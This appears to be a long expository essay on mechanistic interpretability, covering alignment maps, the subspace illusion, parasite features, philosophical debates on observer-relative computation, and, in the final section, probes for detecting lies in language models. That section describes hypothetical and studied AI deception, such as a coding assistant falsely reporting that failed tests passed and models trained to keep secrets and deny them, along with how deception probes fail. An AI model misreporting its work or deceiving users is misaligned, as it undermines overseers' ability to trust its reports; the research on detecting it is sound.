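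The proof works because an invertible map can act as a lookup table that carries out the algorithm. If every input has its own activation vector, the map can assign any values of the algorithm's variables to that vector. A swap then produces a new combination of values, which the inverse map has to turn back into an activation vector. The network doesn't determine which vector this is, so we can choose one that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

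Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice, using an invertible neural network. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found. The invertible network scored almost perfectly in all three layers. It also scored over 80% when applied to a network with random weights.

They then tested Pythia language models on the task from the Koopman experiments, which is to choose "Anna" or "Ben" as the person who receives the drink. The algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. With the flexible map, the match was perfect for untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores throughout training. The theorem does not cover these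 results, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect knowledge of the network and its activations. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. The maps they trained worked on new sentences, but failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training. One algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object and does everything else in the last step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for this algorithm.

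A high score from a flexible map is therefore poor evidence that a network runs an algorithm. A test on new names is one way to expose the problem. Geiger and colleagues had run a similar check with rotations. On small random networks, rotations could not raise the score above chance, but they could once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Philosophers who ask when a physical system runs a program often respond to this problem by restricting which maps count, and the obvious restriction here is to allow only linear maps.

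### The subspace illusion

In 2023, researchers were already debating whether linear maps were safe. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so h₃ appears to carry the signal. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) instead adds 2 to each of the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. This second swap works by taking the difference between the inputs in h₁, which the output ignores, and using it to change h₂, which is normally inactive but affects the output.

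Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 on the task with two names. They used alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names, once in the MLP neurons of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that later matrices map to zero and repeated the swap. In the table, a reduction of 100% means that the model no longer scores the right name above the other one on average.

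| What they swapped | Reduction in preference for the right name | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

This effect can occur in many dimensions of an MLP. In this model, 3,072 neurons feed into a stream of 768 dimensions, so the next matrix discards at least three quarters of the dimensions in which the neurons can vary.

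Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test also rejects good directions. When they removed the ignored part of the h₃ direction in the three-unit network, only 20% of its effect remained, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, they did not rescale the shortened direction. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect. If we rescale both directions to length 1, as swapping along a line normally requires, both keep their full effect. Neither version of the test favours h₃ in this network.

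There may be no fact for a test to find about whether h₃ or the illusory direction is the real carrier. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction take the role of h₃. The layer has no activation function, so we can call h₃ the real carrier only if we have already decided to describe the network by its units.

Wu and colleagues also considered the 4.2% of changed predictions in GPT-2 a null result. Makelov and colleagues thought the shift in preference mattered, because several such shifts together could change the answer. The strongest evidence against the MLP direction is the first row of the table. If the layer passed on the order of the names, swapping all its neurons should have had an effect, unless two parts of the layer happened to cancel each other out. Both groups found that the residual stream does carry the order of the names.

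### Parasite features

The illusion in GPT-2 relied on dimensions that have no effect on the output of later matrices. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead us even without such dimensions.

They start with a thought experiment about a language model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behavior. They then consider the hypothesis that the subject's gender determines the verb's number, which is absurd because "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both take "is".

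Suppose the model writes a plural verb when its number coordinate is positive, and this coordinate is −0.5 for both sentences. With gender listed first, the activations are (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman". If we replace the "man" activation's component along (1, 1) with the "woman" activation's component, both coordinates increase by 1, giving (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. The swap seems to show that gender controls number, although nothing in the model uses the gender neuron.

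A parasite feature joins a discriminating direction and a steering direction that have no causal connection in the model. The discriminating direction separates the inputs by some property, and the steering direction changes the output when we push activations along it. The paper doesn't fully formalize "no causal connection", but it suggests two signs of it: the two concepts are unrelated in the training data, or moving along the discriminating direction doesn't affect where steering changes the output.

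Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join any two such directions if the inputs are well enough separated. Suppose a swap between the two groups changes the discriminating value by at least 2d. Let m be the largest steering value of any input, ignoring signs, and let s be the value beyond which the output is certain to change. In the worst case, a swap has to move an activation from −m to s, so the map must multiply the difference between groups by more than (m + s)/2d. It also multiplies differences within a group, which should not change the output. If these are at most r, and every input is at least g away from a steering threshold, a suitable multiplier exists when

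g/r > (m + s)/2d.

Tight, well-separated groups of inputs therefore make parasite features easier to produce. The paper proves a similar theorem for pure rotations, under stricter conditions.

To look for parasite features in real models, Sutter and colleagues rotated the activations, applied an invertible linear map to just two coordinates, and swapped one of the two. In Pythia-1B, this made the subject's gender control the verb's number, most strongly at layer 4. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. The hypothesis that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number is implausible, because the unmodified model writes "is" after both "man" and "woman".

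Two-digit addition is more worrying, because the hypothesis is plausible. We carry a one in 27 + 64 = 91, because the units add up to more than 9, but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If a model has a variable for carrying, copying its value from the second sum into the first should give 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B using rotations. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, with the best results at layer 20.

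But removing the two coordinates only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this doesn't prove the two coordinates are unused. The researchers could also use the same separation between sums to change answers by amounts other than 10, which carrying would never do.

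They then moved sums to different points on the plane formed by the two coordinates. Sums with and without a carry lay in separate places, but moving a sum to any of these places did not change its answer. The answer changed only when a sum was moved away from where sums normally lie. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

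Sutter and colleagues stress that the discriminating and steering directions were at right angles on the plane. That is weak evidence, because the learned map can stretch the plane, which changes the angle. A better test is whether the two groups lie in regions with different outputs, since stretching doesn't affect that. This also suggests that if swapping one coordinate changes the output but swapping the whole plane does not, the coordinate probably isn't a variable the model uses. Swapping all the MLP neurons in GPT-2 revealed the same problem with the direction there.

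The model may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a nonlinear form. The experiments show only that this linear map didn't find it.

### How many explanations fit one small network?

Even if we allow no rotations, many explanations can pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check the possible explanations one by one.

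They first looked for circuits that give the right answers without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched them under interchange interventions. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

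Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median grew from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between neurons and an algorithm. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different explanations even if they differ by one neuron that does almost nothing. Running a circuit alone also shows only that it could produce the answers, not that the full network relies on it. And XOR has four inputs apart from added noise, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source inputs for telling explanations apart. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates,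 up to a total of four gates.

A network trained on a harder task may therefore have fewer valid explanations, but there is no sign that it has only one. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### When are two explanations the same?

To decide whether thousands of explanations are a problem, we need to know which of them really differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

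Nobody can list all those networks, so they instead make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the explanation. Then they check whether each variant's activations are closer to those of its own original or to those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. The score is near 1 if variants are closer to their own original about half the time, and 0 if they always are.

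One test of this used transformers built by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sorted the list, and two counted its entries. Pairs of models with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged only 0.01. On the task with two names, GPT-2 and Pythia models, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits, averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

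The method is useful for checking whether an explanation of a small model might carry over to a large one. But it requires knowing which parts of a model lie outside the circuit, and Méloux and colleagues found that a model can have many valid circuits. Altering one model also produces only close variants of it, not every network that could implement the same algorithm.

### What interventions can rule out

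A failed swap is more informative than a successful one. In the network that computes "x₁ and x₂", one failed swap showed that h₁ doesn't hold x₁. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the right alignment may not be among the maps the researcher tried. In the equality network, the search over neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60, although another set of neurons reached 0.73.

A successful swap supports a limited claim. As with the direction that makes a model refuse requests, it doesn't show that we have found the only mechanism. Joshi and colleagues add that the effect may not hold under untested conditions, such as new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. You can tell them apart with a magnet, but not by looking at them or weighing them.

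The best interventions are ones for which rival explanations predict different results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in areas on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, or the two might support each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. So either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

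However, no intervention can distinguish between descriptions that differ only in their coordinates. The earlier vector (3, 1) has coordinates 2 and 1 in the basis (1, 1) and (1, −1). Setting its first native coordinate to zero gives (0, 1), which lowers both coordinates in the other basis by 1.5, to 0.5 and −0.5. The intervention is simpler to describe in the native basis, but both descriptions predict the same output.

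## Is what a network computes relative to the observer?

If no intervention can distinguish between descriptions that differ only in their coordinates, what a network computes may seem to depend on who is describing it. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly in relation to brains and ordinary computers. Some concluded that almost any object can be described as running almost any program.

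### A rock that runs a program

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam helped to establish functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right kind of program. He attacked the view in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), with an argument that Chalmers (1996) sets out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

A rock's surroundings affect it constantly, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can call the states it passes through in each of the seven minutes s₁ to s₇, and compare the rock with a machine that switches back and forth between two states, A and B. If A stands for "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B for "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine would. The same method works for any other machine that takes no input, because we group the rock's states after we know what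 they are.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He said it was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall but would miss the deeper problem. In his view, being a computer depends on an observer, as being a chair does. We might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they function as chairs only for people who use them or regard them that way.

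### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that a program also determines what would happen in circumstances that never arise. Putnam's construction doesn't guarantee that B would still have followed A if something had jolted the rock at 12:03. It also doesn't specify which states of the rock correspond to any program states that this run never reaches. So the rock matches a record of one run, but that isn't enough to match the program.

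In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a 2002 reply to Chalmers, Bishop defends only the weaker claim that any open physical system matches such a record over a limited time. That claim doesn't threaten interpretability, because researchers want to know what a network would do if they changed its input or activations.

However, Chalmers found that requiring the right behaviour in other circumstances isn't enough by itself. An object meets this requirement for every program without input if it contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where we set it. For programs with input, it also needs a memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. The object then counts as running every program that would give the same outputs as it does. For example, suppose one machine always outputs 0, and another works out whether a number is prime but then outputs 0 in either case.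 If we attach a dial and a memory to the first machine, it also counts as running the second one's program.

This is possible because each state of the memory follows only one sequence of inputs, so we can look up which state the prime-testing program would have reached after that sequence and match the memory's state to it. The theorem that matches any algorithm to any suitable network similarly requires that different inputs always produce different activation vectors.

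To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires a program's state to have several parts that can vary independently, each in its own region of the object. The trick then works only if every part also records the previous state of all the others. For a program with three parts, the object would have to triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large, so no real object could do this.

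In a neural network, the obvious counterpart of a region is a group of neurons. But requiring a separate group for each variable would exclude the best available account of the network that learned hierarchical equality, because the algorithm's variables matched the network only after a rotation of its axes. Chalmers himself suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory. He also shows that the trick works again without any condition of independence. Interpretability researchers later faced the same problem with alignment maps, where a strict rule excludes good descriptions but any description is allowed if there is no rule.

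### One gate, two functions

Some ambiguity survives even the strictest version of Chalmers's reply. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, give an example from earlier work by Spencer and colleagues. An electronic gate has two inputs and one output:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V |

If 5 V means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes AND. If 0 V means "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR. Asking what the gate would have done with other inputs doesn't settle which function it computes, because the table covers every input and both readings fit every row.

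Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what a system computes always depends partly on an observer's choice of labels. Their main concern is consciousness, which they think can't depend on anything that needs an observer. But the gate example raises the same difficulty for claims about what a network's hidden units compute.

The freedom to choose labels has limits, though. Of the 16 possible functions from two true-or-false inputs to one true-or-false output, this gate can compute only eight, even if we choose the labels separately for each of the three wires. XOR isn't one of the eight, because it gives each output for two of the four input pairs, whereas this gate gives the same output for three pairs and a different one for the fourth. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge in a footnote that the number of consistent readings falls as a system becomes more complex.

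In a language model, we can usually assume that the inputs and outputs stand for particular words, so only the labels of the values in between are open to choice. In the algorithm for hierarchical equality, for example, we could let 1 mean that the left pair is different instead of the same and adjust the last step to match, which amounts to changing a sign. When ICA separates recordings of two people talking, it also leaves the signs of its components undetermined, but we don't take that as a reason to doubt that there were two people.

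### The argument applied to networks

For neural networks, the case for observer-relativity has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Several descriptions of a network fit all the evidence.
2. Nothing in the network selects one of them.
3. So the description we select reflects our choice and not the network.

The first premise is true of descriptions that are exact translations of each other, such as the two readings of the gate or two bases for the same layer. Other descriptions may fit only the evidence collected so far. XOR, for example, has only four possible inputs, so few experiments could rule out any of the thousands of explanations for small XOR networks.

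Some descriptions of what a network computes are compatible with each other. Chalmers points out that a single computer can run several programs at once, and that a brain probably implements many, depending on the part and the level of detail we consider. Shagrir regards this as a serious problem for the theory that running a program is enough to have a mind, because one object might then have several minds. Someone explaining a network's behaviour can simply accept that more than one description is true.

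The conclusion is also stronger than the premises justify. Chalmers accepts that computational descriptions are observer-relative in the weak sense that we choose which one to use, but whether the system fits that description is still an objective question.

Most of the dispute is over the second premise. Its critics have proposed several ways in which a network might select its own description.

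### Invariants and natural descriptions

We could keep only what the descriptions have in common instead of choosing among them. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, compare this to a triangle, whose angles stay the same when we rotate or swap the coordinate axes. The two readings of the gate agree that exactly one of the four input pairs gives a different output from the others. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend looking for what stays constant across conditions. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stays fairly consistent during training, even though the components that carry it out change.

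This approach requires us to decide which changes merely redescribe the network. Rotations preserve the angles between directions, but other invertible matrices generally don't. If we count every invertible function as a redescription, almost nothing is preserved except which inputs a layer maps to different activations and which outputs those inputs lead to.

We could allow only natural descriptions, which would exclude artificial groupings like "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇". Chalmers doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would let us do this. Networks offer a better candidate for such a distinction than rocks do, because their layers multiply their input by matrices and so can easily use any information that a linear map can extract. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention this as a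 partial reason to prefer linear maps. But they also cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence by using a vector's direction for each symbol and its size for the symbol's position, which a linear map can't separate. Parasite features show that linear maps can also be too permissive.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reject the second premise. They argue that a network contains its own explanation in the internal steps that produce its output. An explanation we give is faithful if the intermediate values it predicts closely match the network's activations at every layer. This criterion excludes explanations that reach the right answers by the wrong steps, but it doesn't select a basis, because we can rotate the predicted and actual activations together without making the match any worse. If an explanation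 is stated in terms like "the left pair matches", we also need an alignment map to turn it into activations before we can compare them, so we still have to decide which maps to allow.

### Two patterns in the same data

Another option is to choose the simplest description. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses a version of this idea, counting a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, suppose each of ten rows of 90 dots alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so that the rows form vertical bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars takes far fewer. If some dots are the wrong colour, we can describe the bars and list the exceptions.

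If a random quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern. If half are wrong, the list takes 900 bits and the description saves nothing.

Patterns in this sense don't depend on an observer, but the same data can contain more than one. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones relies on a simple pattern and accepts that it will often be wrong. Brown uses a more complicated one that also correctly predicts some of the dots Jones gets wrong. Both make money, Brown by being right more often and Jones by placing more bets with less effort. Which pattern is better depends on how the losses from errors compare with the effort of avoiding them. Dennett contrasts both patterns with those of astrology, which no one has ever got rich by betting on.

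Dennett describes a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. We could predict what the computer will do next by applying the rule to trillions of cells, or by working out the best chess move. The second method is far quicker but sometimes fails, because the program may play badly. Similarly, a researcher who describes a network by an algorithm instead of its weights can predict its behavior with much less effort, but some of the predictions may be wrong.

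Rival descriptions can also disagree. Dennett argues that two accounts of someone's beliefs might be equally successful overall but make different predictions about an important decision, with each account's failures counted as noise. In that case, he argues, there may be no deeper fact that makes one account right, and the choice is up to the observer. He therefore finds it too reassuring to compare different accounts of what a person thinks to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, as the philosopher Donald Davidson had done, because those scales only give different numbers for the same temperature.

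In a footnote, Dennett imagines two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but think it is running different programs. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are the errors. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

The simplicity of a description may also depend on the language we write it in. Martínez has helped to develop a later criterion for real patterns based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Changing the programming language alters this length by at most a fixed number of bits. The choice of language hardly matters when one explanation is far shorter than another, but it could change which of two explanations is shorter when their lengths are nearly equal.

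### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

Geiger and colleagues give the most detailed treatment of what it means for a neural network to implement an algorithm. They say a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after we translate the network's variables into new ones. Which algorithms a network implements therefore depends on which translations we allow. If we allow all of them, the any-algorithm theorem applies, and every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task.

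Surprisingly, they are inclined to accept this, because a translation gives us control over the network, at least in principle. For any change to a step in the algorithm, we can use the translation to find the change to the network that would have the matching effect.

They illustrate the problem with two circuits for hierarchical equality. The first checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the results. The second also checks the left pair, but works out the final answer directly from all four objects. It has no variable for whether the right pair matches, but we can define one by saying that the right pair matches exactly when the result for the left pair agrees with the final answer. This definition is always correct, and it makes the second circuit an exact translation of the first.

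Suppose we want the second circuit to behave as if its left pair matched. Changing its result for the left pair isn't enough, because the final answer doesn't use that result. We also have to replace the rule for the final answer with one that depends only on the right pair, which means supplying a step that the circuit lacks.

Geiger and colleagues recognise that many people would deny that the second circuit runs the first one's algorithm. They think this intuition is about explanation. The claim that the circuit implements the algorithm may be true without explaining much, because a good explanation should also help us predict what the system will do in new cases. We need such predictions because we usually see only a small sample of a model's behaviour, we may want to know how it will behave after further training, and a task like summarising text has no complete list of cases.

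Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares the results for the two pairs, the same method should work with arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, we should conclude that whatever registered "same" for faces doesn't represent sameness in general. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence from a 2025 study of language models by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. One task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira.

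This is the best reply to the second premise, because preferring a description doesn't make it succeed on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues also say that even large reversible networks failed to learn the complicated maps whose existence the theorem guarantees. That overstates the difficulty, since such maps reached near-perfect scores in several of the experiments. The maps' failure on sentences with new names is stronger evidence against them.

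Testing on new inputs still leaves some choices to the observer. Geiger and colleagues concede that good explanations depend on the goals, interests and background knowledge of the people who use them. They also expect the right limits on translations to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. An account of how a model adds two-digit numbers may fail for three-digit numbers, and whether that matters depends on why we wanted the account. But once we specify the inputs and how many errors we will tolerate, the network determines whether the account passes.

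Mistakes are harder to account for. Suppose a network follows the algorithm for hierarchical equality, except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. We could write this exception into the algorithm, which would then describe the network perfectly and imply that it never makes a mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer a less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons to do so. The original algorithm is simpler, and a larger system that contains the network might treat its answer as an error and correct it. The second reason depends on facts about the system, but the first raises the same problem as Dennett's machine, where two people could both have a simple description and disagree about which outputs were errors.

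### Which choices can be wrong?

Ma and Kanai divide the observer's choices into three groups. The first consists of labels, such as calling 5 V "true". The second covers what belongs to the system, how to divide its states into variables, and which interventions to consider. The third is the level of detail, which they think the system's dynamics can settle once we have made the choices in the second group. Like Bishop and Nasuto, they are writing about consciousness, but the division is useful for any claim about what a system computes.

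Changing a label doesn't change any prediction, so a label can't be wrong, but a division into states can be. Suppose our gate treats every input below 2 V alike and every input above 3 V alike. If we group 1 V with 4 V, we predict that swapping one for the other never affects the output, and an experiment will show that it sometimes does.

Bishop and Nasuto reply that physical facts alone never settle how to divide a system into states or where to draw its boundary. They regard any description, however well it fits, as a map that someone has drawn. They build on Alexander Lerchner, who argued in 2026 that even calling something a "hidden state" means applying a label. In his example, the same changing voltage could stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or for stock prices.

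Ma and Kanai have the better argument, at least for the claims interpretability researchers make. They agree that every scientific description requires choices. But if we identify a state by what happens when someone changes it, experiments can prove us wrong, which can't happen when we merely rename a voltage.

Bishop and Nasuto also describe a chess program whose output controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it. Whether it is playing chess may depend on its use, but it compares the same numbers in the same order whether people use it for chess or for the lights, and mechanistic interpretability is largely about steps of that kind.

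Ma and Kanai's third group is less convincing. They mention several ways to let a system's dynamics determine the level of detail, but acknowledge that these can select different levels in the same system, so someone has to choose between them. The result also depends on the choices in the second group. Those choices are easier for artificial networks than for brains, because engineers specify the units and connections, but they still have to be made. For instance, whether a transformer's residual stream has special axes depends on whether we fold the learned gains into the neighbouring matrices.

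### Four meanings of "observer-relative"

The phrase "observer-relative" can refer to four different claims, which the table separates by what the description is relative to.

| Relative to | What the observer chooses | Example | Can evidence count against the description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Axes, units or labels | AND and OR for the same gate | Yes, and equally against its translations |
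| A method | The algorithm, its settings or its random seed | SAE features that appear with only one seed | Yes, but another method may give a different description that also passes |
| An interest | The level of detail, the inputs or the acceptable error | The patterns that Jones and Brown bet on | Yes, once the observer has stated the interest |
| Nothing that anyone can check | A mapping made to fit after the fact | Putnam's rock | No |

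Only the last would make it pointless to ask what a network computes. A description can be relative in more than one way at once. For instance, the number of components in a brain scan is a setting of the method, but researchers may choose it to suit the level of detail they want.

The any-algorithm theorem supports the fourth claim, but only when we put no limits on the alignment map. Saying that a network implements an algorithm under some invertible map tells us almost nothing about the network except that it solves the task. If we allow only rotations of its second layer, the claim could be false. In the hierarchical equality network, the best rotation that researchers found for that layer did little better than guessing. The theorem's result is much worse than relativity to coordinates because it counts every invertible function as a change of coordinates. This is a reason to state which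 maps we allow before we test a description.

The instability of SAE features sometimes supports the second claim and sometimes only the first. For instance, two sets of features for activations on a circle may differ only in their coordinates. When training runs settle into different local minima, the resulting features may not be translations of each other. Features that appear with nearly every seed may still depend on the method if all the runs used the same width and sparsity.

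We can still check a feature that is unstable in either way. If someone says that it responds to words beginning with "Tor", we can run the same SAE on new text and see whether it does.

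## What can internal measurements show about deception?

Suppose a coding assistant says that its program passed every test when one test failed. The statement is false, but the assistant may have misread the results. To deceive the user, it would also have to believe that a test failed and intend the user to think otherwise. It could also deceive without saying anything false, by listing the tests that passed and leaving out the failure. Checking the test results wouldn't show what the assistant believes or intends, so researchers have looked for signs of both in models' activations.

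### What counts as a lie?

A deception probe learns from labelled examples, and the labels depend on how deception is defined. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) looks for statements that the model believes are false, and leaves out intent to avoid the philosophical uncertainty around it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, even if the model is playing a character when it makes the statement.

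| Example | False? | Believed false? | Contradicts the ordinary assistant? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misreads the results and reports a pass | Yes | No | No | No |
| It wrongly thinks a test failed, and reports a pass to hide this | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It mentions only the tests that passed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Playing a flat-earther at the user's request, it says the Earth is flat | Yes | Depends whose belief counts | Yes | No |

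Falsehood is the easiest of these to label. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for belief. The conversation may contain the fact the model contradicts, such as a test result. The model may give a different answer once the researchers remove the pressure to lie. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact.

Benchmarks rely on similar evidence. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), one dataset uses models trained to know a user's gender and keep it secret. A model's denial that it knows the gender counts as a lie if its answers in parallel tests show that it does. In another dataset, an answer about biological or computer security counts as a lie only if it contradicts the one the model gave before the request became harmful.

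Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raised conceptual problems with deception detectors in 2025, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say their own definition avoids many but not all of them. Even with that definition, we can only measure a detector's error rate against examples whose labels we already trust, but the lies we most want to catch are those where we don't know what the model believes.

### Two probes, one training set

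Suppose a network's activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 if the model's statement is false and −1 if it is true. The second is 1 if the model intends to mislead and −1 if it doesn't. In the training data, every false statement is an attempt to mislead and every true one is sincere, so all the examples lie at (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

A falsehood probe, with weights (1, 0), and an intent probe, with weights (0, 1), both classify every example correctly. When the model recites fiction, its activation is (1, −1), and only the falsehood probe classifies this as deception. The reverse is true for a misleading truth, at (−1, 1). Collecting more examples of the original kind would not help us choose between the two probes.

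Adding fiction labeled as honest to the training data would rule out the falsehood probe. It would still allow a probe that classifies a statement as deceptive only when it is both false and meant to mislead (its coordinates must sum to more than 1). That probe differs from the intent probe only on misleading truths, so we would need examples of those too.

A privileged basis would not solve this problem. Even if both of these axes belonged to such a basis, the training data would not determine which of them we meant by "deception".

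### Flat-earthers and square brackets

Real training sets have the same gaps. Von Klinski and colleagues took probes from earlier research and tested them on three language models playing 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. Each character answered about 100 yes-or-no questions, and the same model also answered them as an ordinary assistant. The dataset contains 8,916 responses.

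The researchers measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5. Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94, but they could have done this without detecting lies, because every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and no true answer did. So the researchers placed true and false answers after the same instruction.

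They also built a test in which the model must disobey an instruction to give the true answer. The model is told to calculate 7 + 6 and put the result in square brackets, but the two possible answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
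| The same statements in a chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to be truthful or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new training set | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

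The third and fourth probes come from work on strategic deception by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The third was trained only on true statements, and only the instruction before them changed. In the two-coordinate example, this is like training on (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where only intent varies. Unsurprisingly, such a probe does badly when both answers follow the same instruction.

A low score on the role-play test doesn't always mean that a detector is defective. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's answers as lies when it plays a flat-earther, because the answers give users false information whatever the model's reason. A perfect detector of intent to mislead would fail this test, since a character that the user asked for isn't trying to mislead anyone.

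The probes' results on the brackets test are harder to excuse. A probe that detects intent should treat "(13)" and "[11]" alike, and so score about 0.5, while one that detects falsehood should score close to 1. Most scored far below 0.5. They seem to have learned to recognise disobedience, which usually accompanies dishonesty in their training data because developers train models to be honest.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also made a probe from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", by comparing the activations for the answers "Yes" and "No". It scored 0.20 on the first role-play test and 0.96 on the brackets test, the reverse of the other probes' pattern. They had chosen a counterintuitive sign for this direction based on their own experiments, and that sign seems to be wrong in this setting.

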